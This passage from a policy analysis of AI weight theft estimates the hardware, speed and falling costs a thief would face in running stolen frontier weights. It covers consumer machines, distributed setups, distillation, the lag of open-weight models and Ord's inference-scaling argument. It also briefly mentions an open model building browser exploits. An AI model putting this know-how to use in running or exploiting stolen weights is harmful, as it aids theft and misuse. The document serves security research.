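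Wang and colleagues put ordinary memory at about $3 per GB and the fast memory in data center chips at about $30. V4 Pro would fit in their machine at 4 bits per weight. It uses about a third more weights per token than R1, so it would probably generate around 20 tokens a second. Gaming cards alone are a poor substitute for ordinary memory, because an RTX 5090 holds only 32 GB and V4 Pro would fill 25 of these cards.

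A workstation is simpler if its processor and graphics unit share one large memory. DwarfStar, an inference program by the developer Salvatore Sanfilippo, runs V4 Pro on an Apple Mac Studio with 512 GB. It stores the experts at about 2 bits per weight and the rest of the model at higher precision. It writes 9.56 tokens a second with 32,000 tokens of earlier text. Two Mac Studios together can hold the 4-bit version, and they wrote 11.47 tokens a second in a short test.

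On his blog, antirez, Sanfilippo put the cost of a single-machine setup at about 12,000 (he doesn't give the currency) and said the 2-bit model had written a C compiler for him. This is one impressive anecdote, and it doesn't show how much performance the model lost on long tasks.

A laptop can run V4 Pro in a limited way. DwarfStar can keep most of the experts on the solid-state drive and load them as needed. According to its documentation, this is experimental for V4 Pro on a 128 GB MacBook and suited to inspection and occasional work. With GLM 5.2, another large open-weight model, the method gave about 4.8 tokens a second. The smaller V4 Flash, with 284 billion weights, fits in the same laptop's memory at 2 bits and runs at 34 tokens a second.

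### Machines linked over the internet

Several people, or one person controlling several computers, can also split a model's layers among machines in different places. This slows generation, because each token has to pass through every machine in turn before the model can begin the next one. DwarfStar's developers split V4 Flash between two MacBooks and measured 25.09 tokens a second over a cable but 3.63 over an internet connection with a 152-millisecond round trip.

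Using more machines slows generation further. V4 Pro at 4 bits would need at least seven computers with 128 GB each. At the same delay, passing one token around all seven would take about half a second, so a session would generate fewer than two tokens a second even if computation took no time. An older system, Petals, ran the 176-billion-weight model BLOOM on volunteers' graphics cards at roughly one token a second, according to *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026).

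Running several sessions in turn keeps the machines busier and raises total output, but it doesn't speed up any one session. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (2026) therefore targets work that doesn't need quick responses. Scattered computers could slowly process a long list of documents, but they would be poorly suited to running an agent that has to react to events.

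### Hours per task

The time a task takes is the number of output tokens it requires divided by the number written per second. Successful runs on the customer-service benchmark in *SteerDistill* took about 4,000 output tokens. For a long coding task, the table uses 100,000, an invented but plausible figure for 150 tool calls with reasoning in between.

| Hardware | Model | Tokens a second, one session | 4,000-token task | 100,000-token task |
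|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server memory and two gaming cards | DeepSeek-R1, 4 bits | 28 | 2 minutes | 1.0 hours |
| Server memory and two gaming cards | Kimi-K2, 8 bits | 22.4 | 3 minutes | 1.2 hours |
| One Mac Studio, 512 GB | V4 Pro, 2 bits | 9.6 | 7 minutes | 2.9 hours |
| Two Mac Studios | V4 Pro, 4 bits | 11.5 | 6 minutes | 2.4 hours |
| One MacBook, 128 GB | V4 Flash, 2 bits | 34 | 2 minutes | 0.8 hours |
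| Two MacBooks over the internet | V4 Flash, 91 GB file | 3.6 | 18 minutes | 7.7 hours |
| Volunteers' graphics cards over the internet | BLOOM | about 1 | 67 minutes | 28 hours |

These times cover only writing. Reading takes much longer on a workstation than on data center chips. The median context in a DeepSWE task is 92,000 tokens, and a Mac Studio processing 139 tokens a second would need 11 minutes to read that once. If the software didn't keep the earlier text in memory and had to reread it at every tool call, a single task would take more than a day.

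Models also write more slowly as the text grows. The 4-bit R1 dropped from 28 to 19 tokens a second at 128,000 tokens. Token use varies even more. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) cites a study in which some runs of a task used up to 30 times as many tokens as other runs of the same task. The long-task column is therefore a rough guide. The people who built the systems reported the speeds. Artificial Analysis' *Testing inference at all system scales* lists independent tests of laptops and workstations as due in late 2026.

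### Smaller files that cannot run

Quantization reduces both the size of the file and the memory the thief needs, because the model can run in its compressed form. Other kinds of compression reduce only the file size. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) studied versions that are much smaller to transfer but take substantial work to restore before use. The size of a stolen file may therefore be a poor guide to the hardware needed to run it, since a model compressed to a tenth of its size for transfer still needs its full memory when it runs.

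### One slow copy or many useful ones

The least hardware that can run one slow copy of a model like V4 Pro is a single desktop computer with about half a terabyte of memory. It costs about as much as a used car and needs no cloud account. It could finish about eight long tasks a day, though the 2-bit weights would reduce quality by some unmeasured amount. A server with a terabyte of ordinary memory and one or two gaming graphics cards would avoid most of that loss and work about twice as fast.

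V4 Pro is a fair stand-in for a frontier model of mid-2026. In *SWE-bench Science* (2026), a test of scientific programming, it solved 42% of the tasks, compared with 48% for Claude Opus 5 and 40% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers have since released stronger models, which may also be larger. A model with 5 trillion weights would take up 2.5 TB at 4 bits per weight, which would fill the memory of five Mac Studios.

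Running many useful copies takes far more hardware, because cheap machines gain little from batching. When Wang and colleagues ran six sessions at once instead of one, their machine's total output rose only 1.6-fold, because the sessions in a small batch share few experts. Each session got about 6 tokens a second.

Data center chips have enough bandwidth to run many copies at higher speeds. According to AA-AgentPerf, an eight-chip H200 server runs about 11 V4 Pro agents at 30 tokens a second, and a rack of 72 GB300 chips runs about 4,100. Matching that rack's output would take roughly 13,000 Mac Studios, each running one agent at a third of the speed. Limiting a thief's access to data center chips could therefore prevent thousands of fast copies from running, but would do almost nothing to prevent a single copy from running.

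## How fast is running cost falling, and does a stolen model benefit?

The cost of an agent-hour limits a thief only while it stays high, and AI prices have been falling very quickly. But most of the fall has come from new models that do the same work as older ones for less money. A thief has one set of weights, and the cost of running those weights falls much more slowly.

### The price of a fixed score

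In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) tracked for Epoch AI the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. For each date examined since 2023, Roodman used whichever model could reach the score most cheaply. This minimum cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

The rate differs between tests and slows as a level of performance gets older. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give these figures:

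| | Fall per quarter | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 47% | 13-fold |
| Mathematics | 50–52% | 16- to 19-fold |
| Game puzzles | 39–43% | 7- to 10-fold |
| When models first reach a score | 66% | 75-fold |
| Two years later | 32% | 4.7-fold |

They suggest the slowdown may occur because a company can charge a premium when its model first reaches a new level, until competition and better technology push the price down. Prices can also stay flat for a while. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) notes that costs on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026.

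Roodman and Bye's most striking example of falling costs is on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% at about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop.

Part of that drop was a price cut on a model already on sale. OpenAI announced Luna in June 2026 at $6 per million output tokens and lowered the price to $1.20 on July 30, according to the timeline in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026). At the original price, $0.0004 would buy 67 tokens of output, too few for much reasoning, so the example almost certainly uses the lower price. Without the cut, the drop would have been about 145-fold.

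### New models, cheaper chips and thinner margins

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, found that running cost fell more slowly, by five- to tenfold a year. They calculated the cost of running each full benchmark from archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and records of how many tokens each model used. The benchmarks were GPQA Diamond, practice papers for the AIME mathematics contest, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs. They had only 21 data points for the software repairs, so that estimate is much less certain.

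Gundlach and colleagues' data stop before the price cuts of 2026, which may explain some of the gap between their estimate and Roodman's. Both studies find that the newest abilities get cheaper fastest. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the price of reaching the highest band of GPQA scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold. An earlier study by Epoch AI estimated that prices fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues think their figures are lower partly because they count the extra tokens that reasoning models use, and partly because they leave out the market's earliest years.

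Gundlach and colleagues also tried to separate the causes. Any company can serve an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the chips. They therefore treated the difference between the closed and open-weight price trends as a sign of shrinking profit margins. They divided the open-weight trend by the fall in hardware prices and attributed the rest, about threefold a year, to better algorithms. The three factors multiply, so hardware and margins together must account for the other 1.7- to 3.3-fold. They estimate that each contributed clearly less than algorithms did.

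"Algorithms" here means anything that reduces the computation a task needs, including better training data, mixture-of-experts designs and distillation (training a small model on a large one's outputs). Most of these improvements produce new weights, so they don't help someone who has only the old ones.

### The same ability or the same weights

Luna matched the o3 model's score at 1/725 of the price, but that did not make o3 itself 725 times cheaper to run. Anyone holding o3's weights would still have needed the same memory and the same number of operations per token. The price studies measure the price of an ability, so they don't show how much a thief would pay to keep running the same stolen weights.

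*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measures how different the two trends can be, using 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers. The prices of individual models, tracked from month to month, fell by about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. The price of a given level of ability, estimated each month across all the models then on sale, fell by about 40% a year, with a wide margin of error.

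The whole difference came from new models. The average posted price of the models in the index rose slightly, but buyers got more capable models for their money. In the three months when the price of ability moved most, the prices of models already on sale barely changed. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), which measures the expected cost of getting a correct answer, also attributes most of the gains in cost-efficiency to new models.

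A fall of 40% a year is a 1.7-fold drop, far less than Roodman's 13-fold. Roodman tracks the cheapest way to reach a given score, while Zhu's index covers the whole range of models. Zhu's main results also end in July 2026, just as the largest cuts began. The difference between Zhu's two numbers matters more for a thief, because both come from the same data over the same months.

### Margins, subsidies and finished tasks

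Zhu's 7% is still a poor estimate of how fast a thief's costs fall. Providers may keep an old model's price the same while it becomes cheaper to serve, and posted prices leave out private discounts. A price can also fall when the cost hasn't. Woolf points out that without its 80% price cut, Luna would have compared badly with DeepSeek V4 Pro on cost per task, so competition may have pushed OpenAI to make the cut. A thief pays for chips, power and labor, with no provider's profit margin added and no investor subsidy deducted.

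One reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that AI companies lose money, so falling prices may partly reflect growing subsidies. Subsidies could distort the estimated rate of decline, but only if they keep growing relative to cost. Suppose true costs fell fivefold a year while prices fell 13-fold. After three years, a company that started out charging five times its cost would be charging 28% of its cost. Some companies might accept that for some models, but the many independent companies that serve open-weight models could hardly do so for long, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the closed-model trend was only slightly faster than the open-weight one.

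Another reader objected that benchmark scores leave out the retries, checking and human review that real work needs, so the cost of a finished task could fall much more slowly than the cost of a correct benchmark answer. Zhu's data show no clear fall in the price per completed task, but they can't settle the question because they rely on token counts measured once, in the summer of 2026, and applied to every earlier month. Zhu says the data can't test the decline that Epoch AI reports.

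Prices per token are an even worse guide to the cost of a task. Zou (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, compared eight reasoning models on 12 kinds of task. In 32% of the comparisons, the model with the lower list price cost more to use. Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 80% below GPT-5.4's but cost 38% more across the tasks. Models differed greatly in how much they reasoned and how many turns they took, and repeated runs of one model on one question could differ almost tenfold in reasoning tokens. Roodman and Gundlach et al. avoid part of this problem by pricing whole benchmark runs, but a multiple-choice exam is still very different from a day of an agent's work.

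The cost of running an agent depends heavily on the price of cached text, which is text the model has already read. Woolf estimates that it accounts for 96% to 99% of coding agents' spending on tokens. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the same input and output prices as Fable 5 but a 75% lower price for cached text, which Woolf estimates made it 70% to 75% cheaper to use. An index of input and output prices, like Zhu's, would not reflect that change. A thief's expense for cached text comes from the memory and bandwidth it uses, so hardware and serving data are a better basis than posted prices for estimating a thief's costs.

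### More chips and better chips

The world's capacity to run AI is growing quickly, but more capacity doesn't necessarily lower the cost of running each agent. If the number of identical chips doubles and rents stay the same, twice as many agents can run at the same cost each. A thief might find it easier to rent or hijack chips, but wouldn't get more agents from each chip.

Recent shipments of TPUs, Google's AI chips, have grown in both number and computing power per chip. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the previous quarter, while their total computing power doubled. Most of that increase came from the extra chips, since the average chip was only about 1.2 times as powerful.

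Li's two growth figures for the whole market, 4.6-fold for running agents and 2.6-fold for 8-bit arithmetic, both include growth in the number of chips. Dividing the first by the second removes that growth and shows that a given amount of arithmetic capacity supported about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier, thanks to better memory and faster links.

The fall in cost also depends on how much more arithmetic a dollar buys each year. If we assume it buys 1.3 times as much, a dollar spent on chips would run about 2.3 times as many agents. This is an average over all the chips in use, and it leaves out any change in how heavily operators use them.

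Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) points to a smaller gain. It models the world's NVIDIA GB200 and GB300 racks running a fixed model, Kimi K2.6, with a fixed amount of text per request. Memory bandwidth is growing 4.1-fold a year and arithmetic 3.4-fold. The slower of the two sets the limit in the long run, so capacity for the fixed model grows at the same rate as arithmetic, about 3.4-fold a year. On that basis, the gain per dollar would be only the assumed 1.3-fold a year. Epoch's analysis was published in May 2026, before Li's index, and allows less for improvements in memory size and links.

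Better chips arrive in steps, so a particular thief may do much better or worse than the average. At the illustrative rents used earlier, moving from H200s to a full GB300 rack cuts the cost of an agent-hour by a factor of about 21, or about 7 if better tuning could triple the H200's output. Switching suppliers can bring smaller gains. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reports that Google's TPUv7 ran the open-weight model Qwen 3.5 397B with up to 50% better performance per dollar than NVIDIA's B200 and B300. But a thief who bought or hijacked older chips gets none of these gains without replacing them.

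Renting chips has its own risk, because a shortage could raise rents. Epoch AI's article estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, much faster than supply. If rents double while each chip runs twice as many agents, the cost of an agent-hour stays the same.

### Better software for the same file

A thief can also get more from the same chips by updating the serving software. Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025), in *InferenceMAX™*, describe yearly jumps from new hardware and continuous improvements from software. Much of this software is free, so a thief could download the improvements too. SemiAnalysis reports in *AgentX Methodology and Datasets* that companies working with its benchmark contributed more than 50 changes to serving projects such as vLLM and SGLang.

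Some of the largest software gains happen only once. Epoch AI estimates that speculative decoding raises total throughput 1.6- to 2-fold. The technique relies on a second, smaller model, which a thief would have to train if they hadn't stolen it too. Quantization is also a one-time gain, and the gain is smaller if the developer already stores the weights in 4 bits.

The gains from tuning are also limited. Epoch AI compared its theoretical model with 111 real runs of Kimi K2.5 and found that the systems achieved about 65% of the chips' rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth. Perfect software could therefore raise output about 1.5-fold where arithmetic speed is the limit and 3.3-fold where memory bandwidth is. In practice the possible gain is smaller, because the 30% also reflects time the chips spend passing data to each other.

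The table combines these gains into a rough estimate. The software range is a guess for a thief who already runs the model competently. A thief who starts with badly tuned software could gain much more in the first few months.

| | Yearly fall in cost | Fall over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Better chips | 1.3- to 2.3-fold | 1.7- to 5-fold |
| Better serving software | 1.1- to 1.5-fold | 1.2- to 2.3-fold |
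| Both, for fixed weights | 1.4- to 3.5-fold | 2- to 12-fold |
| Price of an ability (Roodman) | 13-fold | about 170-fold |

Even the top of the range for fixed weights is well below Roodman's figure. The estimate does not include sudden improvements like the one that may explain Luna's price cut. If OpenAI was able to charge a fifth as much because it had found a better way to serve the same weights, then fixed weights can occasionally become much cheaper to run within weeks. Woolf's timeline doesn't establish how much of the cut came from better serving and how much from a smaller margin.

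The newest models also start out more expensive to run. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running frontier models on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. A thief who takes this year's best model may therefore pay more per task than one who took last year's, even on better chips.

### Distilling the stolen model

Although the stolen file is fixed, a thief can cut running costs by using distillation to create a different, smaller model. The thief has the stolen model produce many worked answers, trains the smaller model on them, and then runs that model instead.

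The smaller model is likely to keep some abilities better than others. *Cost-of-Pass* found that lightweight models did most to lower costs on basic quantitative tasks, while large models mattered most for tasks that depend on knowledge. A small copy might therefore handle routine steps well but lack the specialized knowledge that made the original dangerous. The thief also has to pay to generate the examples and train the model, then test it on the intended work. Training a small copy makes most sense for someone who plans to repeat one kind of task many times.

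Legitimate developers have the same methods, far more compute and no need to hide, so one of them could release a comparable small model before a thief finishes a long distillation project.

### How far behind open-weight models are

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones in cyber capabilities by six to seven months. The best open-weight model on its index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as high as the best closed models had half a year earlier.

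Most people couldn't run a model like that at home, so the lag for ordinary hardware is longer. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) put the best open models that fit on a single consumer graphics card a year or less behind the frontier. That estimate drew on GPQA, two other performance measures, and LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Frontier agents have improved a great deal since then, so the lag on long tasks could now be different. Single-card models have clearly improved too. Qwen3.8-27B, the model in Kim's quantization tests, fits easily on a 32 GB gaming card at 4 bits, and the full version has a near-perfect AIME score.

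That score also calls for caution, because the same model solved fewer than half of Kim's long software tasks. A developer can tune a small model to do well on short problems with known answers, and the problems can leak into its training data. Such a model matches an older frontier model's score before matching its ability, which makes the lag look shorter than it is.

Zhu found signs that leaks are common. One of the paper's tests could check nine benchmarks. On six of them, older and newer models of the same estimated ability scored differently, which fits contamination. Removing those six barely changed the models' ranking, but under two of the paper's three statistical methods, it roughly halved how much rising ability contributed to the fall in prices. Benchmark scores can therefore rank models correctly but misstate the size of the gaps between them. The analysis covers models in general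 and does not show whether open-weight models are more affected than closed ones.

A controlled test also suggests that the catching up is real. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six versions of Firefox at about $1,000 each. It studied security patches that hadn't yet reached users to work out how to attack the unpatched versions. This ability is much closer to what a criminal would want than the ability to score well on an exam, and anyone can download GLM-5.3.

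### The months in which a theft adds risk

If an open-weight model of equal ability will soon be free to download, a theft adds most risk in the months before that happens. Suppose open-weight models match a closed model six and a half months after its release. Someone who steals the closed model on release day has an advantage for six and a half months. Stealing it three months earlier, while the developer is still testing it, extends the advantage to nine and a half months, and stealing it four months after release leaves only two and a half. Any time the thief spends copying the files and getting the model to run also shortens the advantage.

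At the rates estimated above, the cost of running a fixed file would fall only 1.2- to 2-fold in six and a half months. A thief who could afford 1,000 agents at the start could afford 1,200 to 2,000 at the end. Applying Roodman's 13-fold yearly rate to the stolen file would give about 4,000, and the 75-fold rate for new abilities would give more than 10,000. For the period in which a theft matters most, the running cost on the day of the theft is therefore a much better guide than the fast-falling price of AI ability.

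Once an open-weight model of equal ability appears, the thief would usually be better off switching to it, especially if it is cheaper to run. The stolen model keeps an advantage only where the open model is worse in ways that benchmarks miss, such as being less reliable on long tasks or lacking knowledge that its developers left out. The thief could train the stolen model further, but competing developers would be improving theirs too.

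This period would lengthen if leading open-weight developers stopped publishing their best models, or if closed developers kept their strongest systems private for longer. Its length also differs between kinds of harm, so a six-month lag in hacking is little guide to the lag in biology. When the period ends, the ability is still dangerous, but the theft no longer adds much to the danger, because people who could never have stolen the model can download one as good and face the same hardware costs as the thief.

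## Does longer reasoning make stolen weights less useful?

The cost of completing a task depends on the price of chips and how much computation the task takes. Leading models now use far more computation per task than models did before late 2024, because they write long chains of reasoning before answering, or attempt a problem many times and keep the best result. Computation spent while a model is in use is called test-time compute. If a model is dangerous only when it reasons for a long time, stealing it is less useful to a thief who can't pay for that reasoning.

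### Ord's argument

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, made this argument soon after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1. At the time, reports from AI companies suggested that larger training runs were bringing only modest gains. The argument has four steps:

1. Training compute stops growing, or grows only slowly, at about the level of GPT-4.
2. New abilities come instead from spending more compute on each task, for example 100 times as much.
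3. A thief saves the cost of training. That saving no longer grows, and it shrinks about fourfold a year as better algorithms and chips make a GPT-4-level model cheaper to train.
4. The thief still pays for the compute that each task needs. For anyone using the model on the scale of today's leading models, this costs much more than training did.

Ord concludes that the weights become less valuable to steal, and so less important to secure. The size of this effect depends on how many tasks the thief wants done:

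share of total cost saved = training cost ÷ (training cost + number of tasks × cost per task)

The table assumes that training cost $100 million and that longer reasoning raises the cost of a task from $0.10 to $10. All three figures are invented.

| Number of tasks | Saved at $0.10 a task | Saved at $10 a task |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 million | 99.9% | 91% |
| 1 billion | 50% | 1% |

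Longer reasoning makes theft pointless for someone planning a billion tasks and changes almost nothing for someone planning a thousand.

The third step also assumes that weights are worth what it would cost the thief to train a similar model. That is reasonable for a rival company, but a criminal group could not have trained the model at any price, so the weights' value to the group depends on what it can do with them.

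### One percent as many copies

Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the chips used to train a frontier model can then run millions of copies of it. If each task needs 100 times as much compute, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at once. Ord adds that we could equally say the copies run at a hundredth of the speed.

The second description fits a model that reasons in one long session. The agent's hourly cost stays the same, say 10 cents, but a task that took one hour now takes 100 hours and costs $10. To finish within the original hour, the thief would need to run 100 sessions in parallel, which only helps if the work can be divided.

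Very long sessions also need larger KV caches, so fewer sessions fit on each chip, and the number of finished tasks may fall below 1% of what it was. Many short attempts avoid this problem, but the thief then needs a way to recognize the best one.

Longer reasoning increases the compute each task takes for the developer as well as the thief. A thief with 1% as many chips as the developer can do about 1% as much work, however long the model reasons. Longer reasoning therefore limits the total harm a thief can do, but it doesn't put the thief at a greater disadvantage relative to defenders who use the same model.

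### The rule of thumb

Ord offers a formula for comparing a model that reasons at length with one that had more training:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The 0.7 is within a range that Ord takes from earlier research, where using ten times as much inference improves performance about as much as using 3 to 10 times as much training.

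Suppose a model took 10²⁴ operations (FLOP) to train, and someone gives it 10,000 times the usual compute per task. The formula gives an exponent of 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model should perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Ord rounds this to 10²⁷.

The formula also shows how many fewer copies a thief could run if a weaker model reasoned for longer. To match a model trained with 100 times as much compute, the weaker model needs 2 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 2.86 extra orders of magnitude of inference, or about 720 times as much. The thief could run one copy with the longer reasoning for every 720 with ordinary reasoning. This ratio would be 100 if the multiplier were 1 instead of 0.7, and 10,000 if it were 0.5.

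The formula is only a rough guide. Ord warns that the benefit varies by task and, in an October 2025 revision of the paper, adds that gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude.

### Did training stand still?

Training compute grew more slowly than abilities did, but training kept producing better models. In his revision, Ord moved the assumed plateau from GPT-4 to GPT-5. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord said that companies would probably keep increasing the compute they use for pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference. (Pretraining teaches a model to predict text. Reinforcement learning has the model attempt problems and strengthens whatever led to good results.) He expected added compute to contribute perhaps half as much to AI progress as before, with a noticeable slowdown in 2027 or later.

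Anthropic and OpenAI have since published their pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows that this loss fell over time at both companies. Their newer models were therefore better even before they were trained to reason at length.

This improvement didn't always take much more compute. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including reinforcement learning. A reply points out that the statement covers most, but not all, of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest may have used more. For comparison, Ord estimates that xAI's Grok 4 used about 10²⁶ FLOP for post-training alone in 2025.

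Ord's third step is weaker if much of the progress comes from better methods rather than more chips. A rival with plenty of chips but without the developer's methods couldn't train an equally good model for the same money. Stealing the weights would give that rival the benefit of methods it doesn't know.

### What the best results cost per task

Ord's second step, that new abilities come from more compute per task, had strong support when he wrote. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord estimates from OpenAI's published charts that 100 times as much inference raised o1's score on the AIME mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%. OpenAI then demonstrated o1's successor, o3, using 10,000 times as much compute as the small model o1-mini. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord said o3 wrote as much text on one task as the Encyclopaedia Britannica contains.

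OpenAI's current models cost very different amounts to use. The table shows their scores on the Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, as reported in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

| Model | Index score | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55 | $2 | $10 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | $2 | $10 |
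| GPT-6 Astra | about 57 | $10 | $50 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | about 62 | $8 | $40 |

The best of these results are expensive, but not prohibitively so. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's cost at about $4 per task on the index, or about $4,000 for 1,000 tasks and $4 million for a million. Harder tests cost more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% at a cost of $26,000 for the whole test.

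The cost of reaching a given score soon fell. ARC Prize published its GPT-6 Astra result on September 3, 2026. About eleven weeks later, GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra on the index at around 15% of the cost per task. Most of the difference is because Sol's tokens cost a fifth as much. Sol probably also used about a quarter fewer tokens, assuming a similar mix of input and output. That fits OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which says both new models get better results with fewer output tokens.

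Like the drop from o3 to Luna, this saving came from a new model, so it would not have helped someone who had stolen GPT-6 Astra.

### Longer reasoning or larger tasks?

A model may use 100 times as many tokens because it has to reason more about the same problem, or because it is doing a much larger job. Greenblatt (2026) argues in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that only the first should count as inference scaling. Larger jobs take people longer too, since writing a whole program takes more time than fixing one line of it. Greenblatt proposes measuring a model's cost as a fraction of the cost of paying a human to do the same task, and suspects that most progress in 2025 came without an increase in that fraction.

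How much work the copies of a stolen model can do depends on whether the model uses more tokens on the same tasks or on larger ones. If it needs 100 times as many tokens to solve the same problem, the thief gets 1% as much done with the same compute. If each task is also 100 times larger, the thief finishes 1% as many tasks but does the same amount of work as before.

In reply, Ord pointed to data from METR, an organization that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. Up to a point, task length grew faster than compute, perhaps as the fifth power of compute for some models. But the cost per hour of work, measured where each model gave the best value, also seemed to be rising.

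Greenblatt answered that METR's cost curves come from stopping agents partway, so an agent that leaves some steps until the end would look worse than one told from the start to work within a small budget. Ord accepted this point. The curves therefore can't show how much of the extra compute went into harder thinking and how much into larger jobs.

### Does the expense last?

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, published in October 2025, Ord argued that much of the improvement in the first reasoning models came from writing longer chains of reasoning, which companies have to pay for every time someone uses the model. The chains were about 30 times longer in one example, while the models needed only about 1% more training compute than the models they were built on. Reinforcement learning could raise performance without longer answers, but Ord estimated that it took 10,000 times as much reinforcement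 learning to match the gain from 100 times as much inference.

In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI replied that the cost is real but temporary. Developers reduce it by distilling large models into smaller ones, teaching models to reason more concisely, and improving chips and serving software. On FrontierMath, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold. Epoch AI estimated the overall fall in cost at very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year.

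In its reply, Epoch AI also questioned the figure of 10,000. Ord had read it from a few points on charts with unlabeled axes, and better training algorithms can make reinforcement learning much more productive. But Epoch AI cautioned that its own argument may overstate how fast costs have fallen, since distilled models tend to be brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks.

Epoch AI has the better argument about AI companies, because they can replace an expensive model with a cheaper successor. But a thief who keeps the same weights can cut inference costs only through better chips and software.

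Suppose a model needs 100 times as much compute for a task as its owner would like. At Epoch AI's rate, successor models would eliminate that excess in two to three years. Eliminating it for a fixed set of weights would take about 4 to 14 years, at the 1.4- to 3.5-fold yearly fall estimated earlier. Ord's claim that the burden lasts therefore fits a stolen model better than it fits the AI industry, his main subject.

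### Reasoning that the developer has already paid for

The argument changes if the developer does most of the long reasoning during training. Ord distinguishes this from reasoning during deployment, and his clearest example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go.

AlphaGo Zero began with a neural network that suggested moves and estimated who would win. A search program called this network thousands of times to look ahead, which produced better moves but took much more computation. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen. The improved network made the next round of search stronger, and the cycle repeated over 29 million games.

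Ord reports that AlphaGo Zero's final Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, was 5,185 with search. The network alone reached 3,055, the level of a professional player. A thief who stole that network and couldn't afford the compute for the search would still have a professional-level player, because the weights preserved much of what the search had found.

Language models may not improve this far by the same method. In October 2025, Ord noted that no company was yet known to have made the full cycle work for language models, and that it might stall early. But developers already use simpler versions. According to reports that Ord cites, OpenAI may have trained o3 on data from many runs of o1. In reinforcement learning, the model also produces long attempts and learns from the successful ones.

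Epoch AI says reinforcement learning lets models complete tasks that they previously couldn't do with any amount of test-time compute. It can also teach a model to use a long reasoning budget well, whereas an older model given 100,000 times as much compute might waste most of it. Stealing the weights therefore saves a thief more when the developer has spent more on reasoning during training.

### A few very hard tasks

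Ord also softened the original conclusion in the revision, writing that longer reasoning "somewhat" reduces the value of securing weights. Ord adds that it could increase the risk from a thief who needs only a few difficult tasks done, such as finding the information needed to obtain chemical or biological weapons. If extra compute can lift a weaker model to the required level, more models become worth stealing.

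Using far more inference compute than usual can still be affordable when the tasks are few and each normally costs little. If a task normally costs $4, running ten tasks with 1,000 times the usual compute would cost $40,000. By Ord's rule of thumb, that increase would improve performance about as much as using 125 times as much training compute, unless the gains leveled off first, which they may well do for a model that already reasons at length.

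Time may be a tighter limit than money. With 100 times as much reasoning, the 100,000-token coding task used earlier would require 10 million tokens. A single Mac Studio running DeepSeek V4 Pro would need about 12 days to generate them. An eight-chip H200 server running 11 sessions at 30 tokens a second each could finish in about eight and a half hours if the work divided evenly among them.

Longer reasoning helps with some tasks much more than others. Ord expects the largest gains on problems with checkable answers and on work that takes people a long time and calls for methodical reasoning. Searching software for a flaw often has all of these features. Like repeated attempts, longer reasoning does little if the model lacks a necessary fact and can't look it up.

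### When the argument holds

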